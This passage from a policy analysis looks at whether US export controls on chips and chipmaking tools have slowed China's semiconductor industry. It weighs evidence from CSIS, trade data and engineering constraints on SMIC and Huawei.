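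Within the chip industry, Bernstein judged in 2024 that China would probably beat its official targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. CSIS concludes that a field's difficulty predicts progress better than whether it faces export controls. Chinese factories for older chips, which face few restrictions, expanded four times faster than world demand from 2014 to 2025, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

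These comparisons are imperfect too. Some of China's success in chip design, such as Xiaomi's 3 nm processor, depends on foreign foundries, so it isn't fully independent of the chipmaking that the controls restrict. Factories for older chips grew partly because the controls left them as the easiest place to invest.

#### Missed targets

To replace foreign equipment, a Chinese government roadmap from September 2015 called for domestic firms to supply half of the machines for 90–32 nm production before 2020 and 30% of those for 20–14 nm production before 2025. It also called for China to make its own immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030.

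SMIC was only testing a Chinese immersion scanner in September 2025, so China missed its target date for the machine. Supporters can attribute the delay to the controls, but China almost certainly missed its 2020 target too. That target covered machines that most Chinese factories could freely import, and Chinese suppliers still made less than a tenth of all chipmaking-tool sales in China in 2021. The government had set both targets beyond what its industry could achieve.

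Advance buying complicates this further, since it took orders away from SMEE. It also distorts the market share of local toolmakers, which CSIS put at 9.6% in 2023, at the height of foreign buying. If foreign purchases had then dropped by a third and Chinese toolmakers had sold the same amount as before, their share would have risen to about 14% without any progress. Some of the rise to over a quarter by 2026 probably came from a drop in foreign buying.

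#### Toolmakers' research budgets

CSIS collected data on research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Spending grew extremely fast from 2015 onwards, and growth slowed somewhat after 2021, which is evidence against the simple claim that the controls set off a boom. CSIS suggests that the 2022 and 2023 rules may have slowed growth by cutting Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and experts, or that their customers may have been stockpiling foreign machines and had less to spend on local ones. The first explanation would mean that the controls hold back Chinese toolmakers, while the second implies that the slowdown should reverse once the stockpiles run down.

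The data leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment companies, which don't publish such accounts. Huawei's companies may be the most ambitious, so the slowdown might disappear if the missing companies were included.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) looks at CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Those controls leaked, and enforcement weakened over time. But the Soviet Union never bought tens of billions of dollars of Western chipmaking machines a year, so both suppliers and China have much more to lose today if suppliers comply.

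### The dispute between analysts

Supporters of the controls point to SMIC's low yields, its small output of advanced wafers and Huawei's lag behind Nvidia. Feith credits the controls for the gap.

Critics of the controls point to China's investment in chips and to the AI models its developers have produced despite the restrictions. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* reports that the state's main chip fund raised $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024. It also cites Stanford's *2026 AI Index Report*, which found the best Chinese and American models almost level. Spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose by more than 53% in early 2025 even as total chip investment dipped, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that the controls united Chinese companies and officials,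 not all of whom had been committed to replacing American technology.

The best reply on investment is that Beijing would have spent the money anyway. Its 2006 science plan already called for self-sufficiency in chips, the first round of the fund closed four years before the first big US action, against the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Critics can point to the memory maker YMTC, which in 2019 began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain that occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. YMTC acted because it feared US controls, although no significant ones applied to it at the time. This suggests that the threat of controls changes behaviour, and that lifting the rules now wouldn't restore Chinese buyers' trust.

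According to CSIS, the controls clearly increased China's desire to replace foreign machines, but they may not have increased its ability to do so, because they also cut off the parts and advice that Chinese toolmakers used to learn from.

Supporters of the controls can reply that China's strong AI models were trained on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 relied on Nvidia's reduced-speed H800, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), and later models largely on Blackwell chips abroad. Good Chinese models are therefore evidence of gaps in the chip controls, and don't show that Chinese-made chips are good enough. The critics' best response is that the gaps are part of the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists advanced chips sold under licence, third-party computing, older-node technology and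 training for Chinese staff among the channels that stayed open. If Washington can't keep such gaps closed for long, a defence of the controls that assumes they are closed is weak.

Chinese opinion on the controls is less uniform than either side suggests. Beijing hardly mentioned them after the September 2026 summit in Washington. In The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributed this to growing confidence in Chinese-made chips. Another possible reason is that Washington had excluded national-security controls from the talks, according to the US trade representative. Two months later, the state newspaper Global Times quoted a Chinese telecoms analyst, Xiang Ligang, in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. He said that the gap between the top Chinese and American models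 "could persist for quite some time" and named advanced lithography as a remaining bottleneck.

Much of the disagreement is over how soon AI will become decisive. In an issue brief, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) says that if this happens within a few years, it matters a great deal that China has less computing power during those years, whatever happens to its chip industry later. If it takes a decade or more, China will probably have built its own industry by then, and the controls will mainly have cost Nvidia revenue. The brief quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who expects China to win in the long term because of the restrictions "unless AI does something in the short-term". Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. That conclusion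 is consistent with supporting the controls to gain a few years' delay.

### Tool controls on their own

Most of the evidence cited in this dispute mixes three policies. Model quality depends mainly on access to Nvidia chips, which the chip controls govern. The New York Fed's results are based on listings of companies in many industries. There are hardly any econometric studies of the foundry rules. The closest result is from Ando and others, cited by Bonnet and colleagues, who found that Japan's exports of high-end chips to China fell significantly after BIS listed Huawei in 2019. That result concerns one customer and predates the rules on AI chips.

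Trade data up to August 2024 show fairly clearly that tool controls did not reduce the value of the machines China imported. Nellis, in *China Evaded Restrictions to Buy $38 Billion in Advanced Chipmaking Gear*, reports on a congressional investigation that reached a similar conclusion and recommended closer coordination with allies. Supporters of tighter rules use this finding to argue for the MATCH Act, while critics of the existing rules use it to argue that controls don't work.

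No study covers the period since December 2024, when BIS extended its rules to more tools and parts. Chinese purchases have fallen since then. Mark Dougherty, who runs Tokyo Electron's American business, said in 2025 that new regulations had reduced the company's sales to China, according to PYMNTS. He also said that the outcome the US government wanted "has not yet been achieved". The fall in China's share of ASML's sales fits his account, though earlier stockpiling would explain the drop equally well.

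Engineering evidence shows more clearly how the tool controls affect production. SMIC makes few advanced chips even though China has a large stock of lithography scanners, which suggests that SMIC lacks other machines, mostly sold by American companies. But SMIC's inexperience may also limit its output, and the evidence doesn't cleanly separate the two effects.

Huawei's memory shortage is even harder to attribute to one policy. The chip controls keep foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Huawei, while the tool controls restrict the machines CXMT needs to make its own HBM. Lifting the chip controls on HBM would let Huawei ease the shortage with any stacks Samsung and SK Hynix could spare, but if only the tool controls were lifted, CXMT would still need a year or more to install the machines and learn to use them.
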